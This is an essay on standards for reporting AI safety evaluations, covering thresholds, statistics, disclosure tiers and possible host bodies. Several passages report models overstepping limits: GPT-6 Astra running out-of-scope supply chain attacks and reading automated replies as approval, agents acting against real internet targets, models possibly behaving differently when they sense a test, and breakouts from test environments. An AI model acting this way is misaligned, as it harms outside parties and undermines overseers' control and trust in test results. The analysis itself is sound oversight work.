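STREAM's example threat model is a small group trying to make a dangerous pathogen with about $15,000 and no more than undergraduate training in science. This description lets readers judge whether a test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant to that threat.

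A report on a hacking test should clearly describe the attacker and the target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which models had access to a simulated company network, but no login details, and had to take over its research systems. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI disclosed that nobody was defending the network, that an important Windows protection was off, and that a router fault had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Without those details, a reader might conclude that the models could break into any well-protected company.

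In STREAM's example of a threshold, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is much easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger, so the model needs more testing.

Evaluators should also decide in advance whether to compare a model's score or the top of its confidence interval with the threshold. Suppose a model must score below 60% to pass, and it scores 58% on a test with 48 questions. The margin of error is about 14 points either way, so its true accuracy could easily be above 60%. The model would pass under the first rule and fail under the second, so an evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the result can decide whether the model passes.

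Developers usually run several tests, so readers also need to know how the results combine. STREAM gives an example in which the risk level rises if at least three of five named findings occur. Anthropic's report for Opus 4 gave thresholds for individual benchmarks but did not explain how the results would be combined. Companies may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, since a fixed formula can miss something new. Reed and colleagues accept this and suggest that companies publish an indicative set of results beforehand and revise it openly if they learn more.

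#### Safeguards and signs that the model recognised the test

Testing a model with its safeguards on estimates what an ordinary user could get from it, while testing with them off estimates what someone could get by defeating them. STREAM recommends doing both. Turning safeguards off doesn't always raise the score, since one OpenAI model did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards on.

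AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra shows why evaluators have to report which safeguards were active alongside the result. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model in a simulation before its release, with its cyber classifiers, which are filters designed to block hacking, switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, even though the target was outside the permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

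The 29.2% is an estimate of how often Astra might show this behaviour if OpenAI's standard safeguards failed, which matters to anyone deciding how much to rely on them. The safeguards are designed to block the behaviour, so a customer would not see this rate.

The number of runs also matters. Both percentages could have come from 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. The Wilson intervals would then be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, and more runs would make them narrower.

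OpenAI's own test of similar behaviour ranked the two models the other way round, with Sol overstepping in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Both results could be correct, since the tests used different tasks and may have defined a violation differently. But a reader who saw only one result would draw the wrong conclusion about which model is generally more likely to overstep.

The instructions partly explain the attacks. But even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. Astra also often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. To judge the attacks fairly, readers need to see both the reply, which makes them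 more excusable, and Astra's reasoning, which makes them less so.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results. Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings were not real. This could bias the attack rate in either direction, because a model might attack more freely if nothing seems to be at stake, or behave better if it seems to be being tested. Evaluators should report how many runs contained such signs and give the attack rate with and without those runs. This check is only partial, since a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

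#### Human baselines and uplift studies

Under STREAM, evaluators should report how many people were in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and motivated, how much time they had and which tools they could use. Tired or badly paid experts score lower, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

Uplift studies need more detail. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work. On the trial's main outcome (its primary endpoint), 5.2% of participants with a model succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. A post-hoc analysis, separate from the main comparison, estimated the models' effect at about 1.4 times.

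Neither result settles whether models give uplift, though a developer could quote the first as proof that they don't and a critic could quote the second as proof that they do. Only about one participant in 17 reached the primary endpoint, and an outcome that rare provides little information. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. The post-hoc estimate may make better use of the data, but the results can influence researchers who choose an analysis after a trial, so the estimate is better grounds for running another trial than for drawing a firm conclusion. An uplift report should give both figures, identify which one was planned, and state the smallest effect that the study could reliably detect.

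NIST's draft SP 2400-801 deals with how to run such studies. For reporting them, *STREAM (ChemBio)* has a preliminary list based on interviews with people who have done so:

- how the researchers defined a novice and recruited participants
- why they chose the task, and how it differs from the real threat
- what the group without the model could use, since many search engines now include AI
- how they checked that this group did not use AI after hours, and that participants did not help each other
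- what training in AI the participants had
- which models, tools and safeguards the other group had

Several of these can hide a real effect. For example, if the people assigned to work without the model secretly use one at home, the two groups will do about equally well however helpful the model is.

#### The decision and the outside evaluators

Safety results matter because people act on them, so a report should explain how they were used. STREAM asks for the company's conclusion about risk, the tests that contributed most to it, and how long staff had to consider the results before release. It also asks for notable disagreements. For example, if three of eight safety staff thought a model was more dangerous than the company officially concluded, the report should say so and describe how the company responded.

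When outsiders do the testing, their access limits what they can find. Without OpenAI's cooperation, AISI could hardly have tested an unreleased model with its classifiers off. A report should state how many days the outsiders had and whether they could remove safeguards, read the model's private reasoning, and test the final version. The core already covers the developer's power to review or block publication, but in a safety report that entry should also name any findings the outsiders agreed to leave out.

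#### Unsanctioned actions during testing

Safety tests sometimes cause harm. In 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models and later discovered that in 10 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI catalogued 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of the discovery.

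According to OpenAI, the instructions told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them explicitly how they could use it. According to CyberScoop, AISI acknowledged that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, but it had not expected anything so severe.

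An evaluation report should include this information even when the test was about something else. It should give the number of runs for each model, because without it readers cannot tell whether 17 actions by one model and two by another reflect a difference in behaviour or in the amount of testing. It should also give the time between the first action and its discovery, because even a quick response may come after the activity has gone unnoticed for weeks.

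In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. According to the National Law Review, the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. AISI's case would seem to qualify despite the gap in its instructions, because implicit limits count. An agent that misbehaves because an attacker has hidden commands in a web page would not qualify, because the agencies treat those commands as instructions. Evaluators therefore have to find the cause of an event before they can classify it.

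The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Evaluators should count these too, since serious incidents are rare and near-misses show where containment is weak.

An evaluation report may take months to write, which is far too late to notify the owner of a hacked system. The agencies want evaluators to notify affected parties, meet any legal duties to report, and then voluntarily share details with NIST and the National Security Agency. The report can refer to the earlier notice and explain how the incident affected the results.

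### Independent assessments of what companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, compared what eight companies disclosed about tests of their 2025 models. Counting the companies in its table that mention any tests gives:

| Danger | Companies out of eight |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 5 |
| Hacking | 5 |
| Scheming and other misalignment | 4 |
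| Automated AI research | 3 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear in every row, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba appear in none. The criteria for inclusion are lenient. For example, Meta is in the first row because it mentioned tests for Llama 4, although it did not disclose their scope or methods.

The table also shows that four companies ran their final safety tests on the version they released. For one of them, Z.ai, the table lists no tests for any of the four dangers. Knowing that a company tested the released version is of little use without knowing what it tested for.

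Some assessments cover companies' promises rather than their results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

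They found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and that many relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. This matters for the threshold item because readers of a model report can't compare a result with a threshold that the company never made precise. But the scores measure whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A company with a vague policy might still test its models thoroughly.

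Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, argue against merging such scores into one safety rating, after reviewing 373 studies and the public evidence on ten models. They recommend reporting a model's capability, its robustness and its developer's disclosure separately. Their audit of the ten models is exploratory, but the argument is sound, because a dangerous but well-documented model could get the same combined score as a safer model whose developer published little.

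### Three levels of disclosure

Publishing some details of a safety evaluation could help the people it is meant to guard against. A full set of questions about making a pathogen might reveal which steps matter, and anyone could copy a working method for bypassing a safeguard.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biological tests into three levels. The forum, which represents companies that develop advanced models, based the levels on discussions with experts.

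| Level | Who sees it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The research question, general methods, models tested, participants' backgrounds, main findings, limitations, a harmless sample question |
| Controlled | Trusted researchers, government agencies, other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, how evaluators enhanced the model |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

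A cross-domain standard could use the same three levels, with a regulator among those who see the private material. For public benchmarks, the forum wants evaluators to publish their methods and results in full. It also puts a sample question in the public level, with any hazardous details removed. Secrecy is therefore a weak explanation for why none of the three model reports from 2025 included a sample question.

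The forum and STREAM differ most on elicitation. STREAM's full version requires detailed methods, prompts if possible, and the limits on time and tokens. The forum keeps such details at the controlled level, although it admits that many experts wanted them public. Both would allow a compromise in which evaluators publish the hours they spent and the kinds of tools they used, and give the exact methods to an outside body. Readers could then at least tell whether the evaluators spent an afternoon or two months on elicitation.

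#### Results that change the level

In the forum's scheme, the right level of disclosure can depend on the result. An evaluator would normally name the model, but might not if the test found a serious weakness that nobody had fixed. Some experts also want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right, because a weak test can easily miss an ability the model has.

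If evaluators publish details only when the results are harmless, attackers can infer from missing details which models to try. Evaluators can reduce this problem by assigning each detail a disclosure level before the test and leaving as few of these decisions as possible until afterwards. They could also publish a hash of the private plan so that a regulator can later check that the plan hasn't changed.

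#### Whether secrecy hides weak tests

A developer with a poor test has a reason to call its details hazardous. Readers then can't see the questions, and the developer can present withholding them as responsible.

A good public summary removes much of this cover. Whatever else evaluators withhold, they should publish:

- the danger, the type of test, and the number of tasks and runs
- the score, its uncertainty, the human baseline and the threshold
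- the state of the safeguards and the amount of elicitation
- how they scored the answers
- a list of what they withheld, the reason for each omission, and who has seen the material

The twenty-question poison test would fail under these rules even if its developer kept every question secret, because the summary would still show that the test had few questions and a crude scoring rule. Disclosing those two facts would not help a poisoner.

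Someone who reads only a summary of an evaluation can't tell whether the questions are too easy or the answer key is wrong. STREAM deals with this through attestation, in which the developer gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the model report. If the report does this, STREAM does not mark it down for leaving the details out.

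An attestation is more useful when it states what the body checked and what it found. Readers learn almost nothing from "We have received the test materials", but they learn a good deal from "We read all 33 questions, found two with wrong answers, and consider the rest harder than an undergraduate examination", which still doesn't disclose a question. The body should also report its funding and its dependence on the developer for access, since it is doing checks that readers would otherwise do themselves.

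Evaluators should give a specific reason for each omission because some reasons expire sooner than others. The forum suggests that evaluators could share a model's weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Evaluators can publish questions they withheld to keep them out of training data once they retire the test. A commercial secret may stop mattering when the next model appears, but instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous indefinitely. If a report gives "security" as the reason for all four, readers cannot tell which details the developer should eventually publish.

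## Who could write and maintain the standard

The core, statistical and safety items are only proposals until someone turns them into an agreed standard and keeps it current. In October 2024, researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held an online workshop for academics, companies, officials and civil society groups on outside evaluation. According to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), many speakers agreed that evaluators needed more standardised processes and shared terms. Several organisations have since done part of that work, and some are much better placed than others to continue it.

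### Four jobs and seven tests

A standard needs people to do four jobs, which they can divide among several organisations:

- drafting, which means choosing the items, wording them and trying them on real reports
- approving, which means settling the final text and lending it authority
- running the data infrastructure, which means storing completed reports in a form that software can read and keeping the confidential parts safe
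- revising, which means adding, changing and retiring items as methods change

The TRIPOD-LLM group drafted and approved its own medical checklist and planned to revise it. Having one group do everything is quick, but work on the standard stops if that group loses its funding or interest.

Seven tests help to judge whether an organisation could host some or all of this work.

| Test | What to check |
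|---|---|
| Technical competence | Whether its staff have evaluated current models themselves |
| Independence | Whether those who must follow the standard can control the text |
| Openness | Whether outsiders can read the drafts, the comments and the reasons for decisions |
| International acceptance | Whether evaluators and officials in other countries would use the result |
| Speed of revision | How soon a new item can take effect |
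| Secure handling | Whether it can hold hazardous or secret details without leaks |
| Stable funding | Whether the money would survive a change of government or an unpopular decision |

The people who draft the standard need technical competence above all, while those who approve it need independence and acceptance. Secure handling matters mostly for the data.

That security has to protect evaluators as well as developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on access has focused on the developer's secrets and often overlooked the evaluator's. A developer who can see an evaluator's hidden questions, for example, can train the next model on them. Whoever stores the confidential part of a report must therefore be able to keep the questions from the developer and the developer's secrets from everyone else.

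Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many outside assessors are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. They compare this with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. They prefer the model of TÜV, the German inspection system, which grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865. Industry paid for those inspections too, but the money came from many businesses, so no single client could end them by leaving. The organization hosting a reporting standard could pool its funding in the same way. The sum need not be large. At a rough guess, five staff at $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $1 million a year, excluding secure storage.

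### NIST and its testing centre

CAISI, NIST's testing centre, does well on competence and secure handling. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified settings, which no university group could easily offer. In July, the centre and the UK's AISI published a joint report on the Chinese model Kimi K3's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Its chart of results includes 95% confidence intervals, and its joint publication suggests that two governments can agree on how to present a safety result.

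The strongest objection is political. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. One director lost the job in April, within days of getting it, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems.

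The halt does not seem to extend to guidance, since NIST released its draft on uplift studies in late November. The centre could therefore more plausibly draft the standard than approve it. Developers and foreign governments would have less reason to trust its approval if they suspected that the White House had influenced it.

The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more. Some people quoted by the Associated Press think that working closer to the president could raise the centre's prominence and perhaps its funding. They may be right, but an increase that depended on one president's interest would not be stable.

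The Trump administration has also renamed the centre twice, dropping "safety" in 2025 and replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in 2026. The second change follows an executive order on what federal agencies call the technology. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA hurried to change its communications and digital systems to comply. These changes in terminology are a modest drawback for a standard meant to give evaluators in many countries the same vocabulary.

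#### NIST's other programmes

Another division of NIST is gaining relevant experience through AITE, a programme it started in July 2026. Outside experts contribute datasets, and developers submit models to be scored on them. MeriTalk reports that NIST keeps the datasets hidden so that nobody can train on them, and applies common metrics to every model. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. AITE does not collect other people's evaluation reports, but its staff are learning to run shared infrastructure with confidential contents.

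The work of NIST's AI Consortium is closer to drafting a reporting standard. The consortium has brought together more than 280 organisations, and Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists six task groups. One will write standard templates for documenting datasets, models and tests, another will prepare NIST's zero drafts, and a third deals with chemical and biological security.

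According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders know little about what it has achieved. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) says that NIST will probably review applications twice a year. NIST also requires every participant, even an informal one, to be named in their organisation's signed research agreement. This gives NIST a clear record of who contributed, but it excludes critics who have no member organisation to sponsor them, even if their objections are good. Public comments could make up for that if NIST published them, but it did not plan to publish the comments on its benchmark draft.

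NIST's work with Scale AI gives some idea of how fast it works when it shares a job with a company. Scale AI announced the partnership in February 2025 in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, which said the government would create benchmarks and independent bodies would do the testing. The first benchmark, DualChem, came out 20 months later, in October 2026. FedScoop reports that the government chose the subject and Scale AI built much of the benchmark. A checklist should take less time because it needs no new chemistry questions.

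### The unpublished White House framework

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported at the start of August that the text was complete. The White House had still not published it by 10 September.

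According to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report that draws on Axios, the criteria for deciding which models fall under the framework and the method for assessing their hacking abilities are secret, available only to developers and researchers who need them. An official said the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had sent comments on a draft. Companies outside the briefings would have to decide whether to join a scheme they could not read, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out.

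The results are also secret by default. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the outcome of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but he didn't say what the government tested, what result would have worried it, or whether Astra passed.

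Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the full method of a hacking test could help attackers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the government should withhold such details but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It also warns that people will suspect favouritism whether the government clears a model or objects to it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release the text.

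The Cato Institute's distinction is the right one for a reporting standard. The blank form is harmless, so the host should publish it, along with the drafts, comments and votes behind it, and restrict only dangerous answers. The White House, not NIST, made the decision about its framework, but the White House could make the same decision about a standard that CAISI hosted.

### Governments working together

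Of the government bodies, the International Network has the best claim to international acceptance. Its ten members include the UK, whose institute has a far larger budget than CAISSI and regularly tests unreleased models. The Network says its recent name change is part of a new focus on the science behind evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). That narrower focus suits a reporting standard, because governments that disagree about how to regulate AI can still agree on what a test report should contain.

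Members of the Network met industry and civil society groups in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, according to AISI. The Network's guide for outside evaluators and Canada's five general items show that the Network can produce useful text.

The Network has been slower to settle the hard questions. AISI reports that participants in one of its discussions left open what evaluators should share, which measures to prioritize when time and money are short, and how flexible a report template should be. A standard has to answer all three questions. China is also not a member of the Network, so the maker of Kimi K3 would have had no government representing it there. And if every member had to agree to each change, CAISI's political troubles could delay the other nine members.

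These weaknesses matter less if the Network only approves a text that others have written. Governments often find it easier to accept or reject a finished draft than to write one together.

### Formal standards bodies

ISO and IEC have members in many countries, and in 2024 their joint AI committee published TS 25058, a technical specification that gives guidance on evaluating the quality of an AI system. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of such documents, the specification sets no exact metrics or thresholds because these depend on the system. A reporting standard would not need to set them either.

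The usual objection is that the process is slow, and it is a strong objection here. ISO/IEC's description of the specification has a 2022 copyright date, so the work took at least about two years. A checklist can go out of date in that time, as shown by TRIPOD-LLM, which had no row for the harness.

Copyright is a less obvious problem. Under the notice in ISO/IEC (2024), nobody may reproduce any part of the specification, or post it on the internet or an intranet, without written permission, unless using the document requires it. That exception might cover a developer who filled in a form, but probably not a university that put the whole checklist on a free website. Every Eval Ever and similar projects depend on free copying, so ISO and IEC would have to either grant permission in advance or approve a short core that refers to modules that others publish.

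### The developers' own forum

The Frontier Model Forum's supporters can fairly argue that its member companies know the most about testing advanced models and would be more willing to follow rules they had helped write. The forum has done serious work on the subject. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) describes two technical reports, one on tests for advanced models, including simulated threats, and the other on the uses of third-party assessment, such as confirming a developer's own safety tests.

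But the forum's members would be deciding how much to disclose about themselves, which can lead to less disclosure. For example, the forum's disclosure levels for biological tests keep detailed elicitation methods from the public. Whoever drafts a standard should ask the forum which items are impractical or dangerous, and publish its answers, but its members should not have the deciding vote.

### Independent evaluators

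Outside evaluators know from daily work which details get lost. They also work without uniform rules and with much less power than the companies they test, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some of them formed the AI Evaluator Forum to set rules of their own. Transluce's *Governance* states that the nonprofit research group founded and chairs the forum. In December 2025, the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist on the conditions for an independent evaluation, such as who controls the evaluator and any conflicts of interest.

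AEF-1 covers only a small part of what an evaluation report should include, but evaluators use it. METR has attached the completed checklist to assessments of AI companies. There is no comparable evidence that people who run safety tests use any of the research frameworks for reporting.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist has serious gaps. One question covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not staff who recently left the developer, recently consulted for it, or are waiting for a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No", although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic.

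The answer was accurate, and METR had evidently told readers about the job talks anyway, since Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own disclosures. His examples show that a form with narrow questions lets a less careful evaluator answer truthfully and leave out what matters, but they do not show that any evaluator changed a finding.

A second gap is that AEF-1 does not expressly prevent a rival developer from controlling the evaluator, though it does prohibit control by the developer of the tested system. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an outside assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could continue as an assessor. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

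The AI Evaluator Forum had already gone further than AEF-1 in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for assessors that no frontier AI company owns or governs, which would include rivals of the company being assessed. It also rules out assessors that have other significant business with such companies or whose payment depends on their findings. The forum could close much of the gap by adding these conditions to AEF-1.

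#### Why access is not enough

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its models, records and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model is too late, because the worst failures may occur while the company is still training the model or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can examine by querying a model. Apollo Research wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing is sound.

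Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the concern that even very good access may not produce anything outsiders can use. Suppose a developer gives two evaluators full access to its records of 100,000 training runs. One reads 200 runs that the developer recommends and finds no attempts to escape the test environment. The other reads 3,000 runs chosen at random and also finds none. Both can truthfully write, "We had full access and found no escape attempts." The random sample shows, with 95% confidence, that attempts occurred in no more than about 0.1% of runs, or 100 of the 100,000. The recommended sample sets no such limit, because the developer could have left out runs with escape attempts.

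An evaluator's access counts as evidence only when the evaluator reports what the team examined, how it chose that material, what it looked for and how likely it was to notice a problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and encourages them to report disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. Readers depend heavily on these details. *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz's commentary in *Science*, points out that outsiders could not reproduce or verify what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed about models that had broken out of their test environments.

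Evaluators' need for access also affects who should control the standard. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit outside evaluators' access and stop using their services. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. The same hope could influence an evaluator's vote on a reporting item that developers dislike. Evaluators would be good at drafting the standard, but the people who approve it should include some who don't need anything from a developer.

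### Academic groups

The EvalEval Coalition has already done much of the preliminary work. It has a literature review, a public website and a shared data format, and it is running a Delphi exercise on consensus standards. Its main weakness as a host for the standard is its preference for optional fields.

An academic group could follow the EQUATOR method from the start, and TRIPOD-LLM is an encouraging sign that this can be done quickly. But medical checklists rely on journals, whose editors can refuse a paper until the author completes the form. OpenAI doesn't need a journal editor's approval to publish a launch post. Academics also have no obvious place to store classified or hazardous material. Their standard would need backing from governments, buyers or the developers themselves.

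### Three ways to divide the work

The arrangements below are proposals, and each organisation would have to agree to its part.

| Job | Academic route | Formal route | Evaluators' route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | EvalEval Coalition, with a panel that follows the EQUATOR method | NIST's consortium | AI Evaluator Forum, with advice from the Frontier Model Forum |
| Approving | International Network | ISO and IEC | A new council of academics, officials and people who rely on reports |
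| Data infrastructure | EvalEval's repository for public reports, national institutes for confidential parts | NIST | A university for public reports, national institutes for confidential parts |
| Revising | The same panel | ISO and IEC for the core, NIST's consortium for the modules | The council |

All of them could use the same revision rule. Revisers would add an item when published tests on at least two benchmarks show that a setting the standard doesn't yet require can change a score by more than its margin of error. The harness would have met that condition by 2026. Revisers would make an item optional when nearly all reports have given the same answer for two years, unless it concerns a rare but serious event such as an escape. Evaluators would follow the version in force when their test began, so they wouldn't have to reconstruct details they had no reason to record.

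#### The academic route

This route could produce a first version in a year.

| Months | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Merge the existing lists and remove duplicates |
| 3–6 | Hold two rounds of anonymous voting |
| 7 | Meet to settle disputed items |
| 8–9 | Have pairs of people independently apply the form to 20 published reports, including agent, red-team and uplift tests |
| 10–11 | Publish the draft, take comments and answer them in public |
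| 12 | Submit the text to the International Network |

The trial in months 8 and 9 matters most. If two careful people disagree about whether a report satisfies an item, the item's wording is too vague. Afterwards, the panel would revise the modules every six months and the core once a year.

The most likely failure is neglect. Panel members would be busy academics, and many might stop attending after two or three revisions. A paid secretary and fixed two-year terms would help. The Network might also never reach a decision, so the panel could announce at the start that it will publish the text as its own guideline if the Network has not answered within 90 days.

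#### The formal route

NIST's consortium could write a zero draft in nine months and spend three more on public comments. If ISO and IEC then took two years, as they did for TS 25058, a project that began in January 2027 would finish around January 2030. Evaluators could use the draft in the meantime.

The core would change only every few years, so it should contain only items that will probably stay relevant, such as the model's version, the number of runs and the evaluator's funding. NIST's consortium would publish the modules separately and revise them twice a year.

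The final standard would have more authority than an academic checklist, particularly in contracts between countries. But a new administration could stop the work, or the current one could decide not to publish the draft. NIST could protect the project by releasing every draft from the first month on terms that let anyone copy and continue it. If the US government then stopped the work, a standards body in another country could take over without starting again. Even if ISO and IEC finish on schedule, the standard could fail because evaluators have already settled on something else.

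#### The evaluators' route

This route would be the fastest because the AI Evaluator Forum already has a form in use. The Forum could add the core items in two months, have its members try them on their next ten evaluations over the following three months, and send the results to the council for a vote in month six. The council would review the whole standard once a year. After a serious incident, it would have 60 days to decide whether a missing item had kept readers from seeing the danger.

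There is a risk that evaluators would write items that suit themselves and the companies that give them access. Much would depend on who votes. Bak-Coleman describes a rule from two American heart associations, under which a panel member with a relevant company tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. The council could apply this rule to ties from the previous four years, the period that *PNAS* uses. If six of its 15 members had worked for, advised or held shares in a frontier developer or one of its rivals during that time, the other nine would decide. This would be more practical than excluding those members altogether, because so many experts in the field have worked for a developer.

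Developers could still retaliate by giving access only to evaluators who ignore the standard. The council could not force a developer to give an evaluator access, but it could make the retaliation visible by publishing, for each major model, which evaluators had access and whether they completed the form.

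## Getting the standard followed and checking compliance

None of the organizations that might host the standard could make a developer fill in the form. Evaluators will follow a voluntary standard if someone they depend on asks for it. Journals can reject papers that don't meet it, leaderboard operators can decline to list scores, buyers can refuse contracts, and legislatures can require compliance by law.

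### What happened when medical journals asked for checklists

Medicine has the longest record with reporting standards, mostly with CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials. In a Cochrane review, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, to compare journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. Of 27 measures of complete reporting, 25 favoured the endorsing journals, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest concerned whether authors adequately explained how they had hidden the next patient's treatment group from the staff enrolling patients. They did so for 45% of trials in endorsing journals, against 22% elsewhere (pooled risk ratio 1.81, 99% interval 1.25 to 2.61).

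Those evaluations were all observational. Journals that endorse CONSORT may simply attract more careful authors, and few of the evaluations adjusted for such differences.

Hopewell and colleagues (2012) studied abstracts in five leading journals before and after the publication of a CONSORT checklist for abstracts. They counted how many of nine often-neglected items each abstract included. At the two journals whose editors enforced the checklist, the average reached 5.41 items after 23 months, 53% more than expected from the earlier trend. The journals that did not enforce it, including one that recommended it to authors, showed no such improvement.

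In a less encouraging randomised trial at *PLOS ONE*, Hair, Macleod and Sena (2019) assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research either to normal handling or to a group whose authors had to submit a completed ARRIVE checklist. No accepted paper in either group complied fully. The checklist clearly improved compliance with only one item, on how the animals were kept, from 52.1% to 74.1%.

Taken together, these studies suggest that endorsing a checklist does little unless editors also enforce it, and that collecting completed forms is not enough.

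The evidence doesn't apply well to AI companies, which don't publish through journals. The closest equivalents to journal submission are occasions when a company needs someone else's agreement, such as when it enters a leaderboard, bids for a contract or releases a model in a regulated market.

### Conferences, leaderboards and buyers

Academic conferences can enforce reporting standards much as journals do. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers submitted without its checklist, which includes questions on error bars and computing power. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why. The conference could also require the core form for any paper that reports an evaluation, but this would not affect launch posts.

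Leaderboards and shared repositories reach more developers. They could go further than ARC Prize's harness labels by refusing new entries that lack the core answers and marking older ones as incomplete. Developers could still advertise a score elsewhere, as OpenAI did with Astra's 99.9%. A strict leaderboard might also lose entries to a lax one, so the rule would work best if several leaderboards adopted it together.

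According to FedScoop, NIST's testing centre will prepare guidelines and checklists with the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's purchasing agency. The centre will also help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. GSA has separately drafted a contract clause that would give the government rights to evaluate the AI systems it buys.

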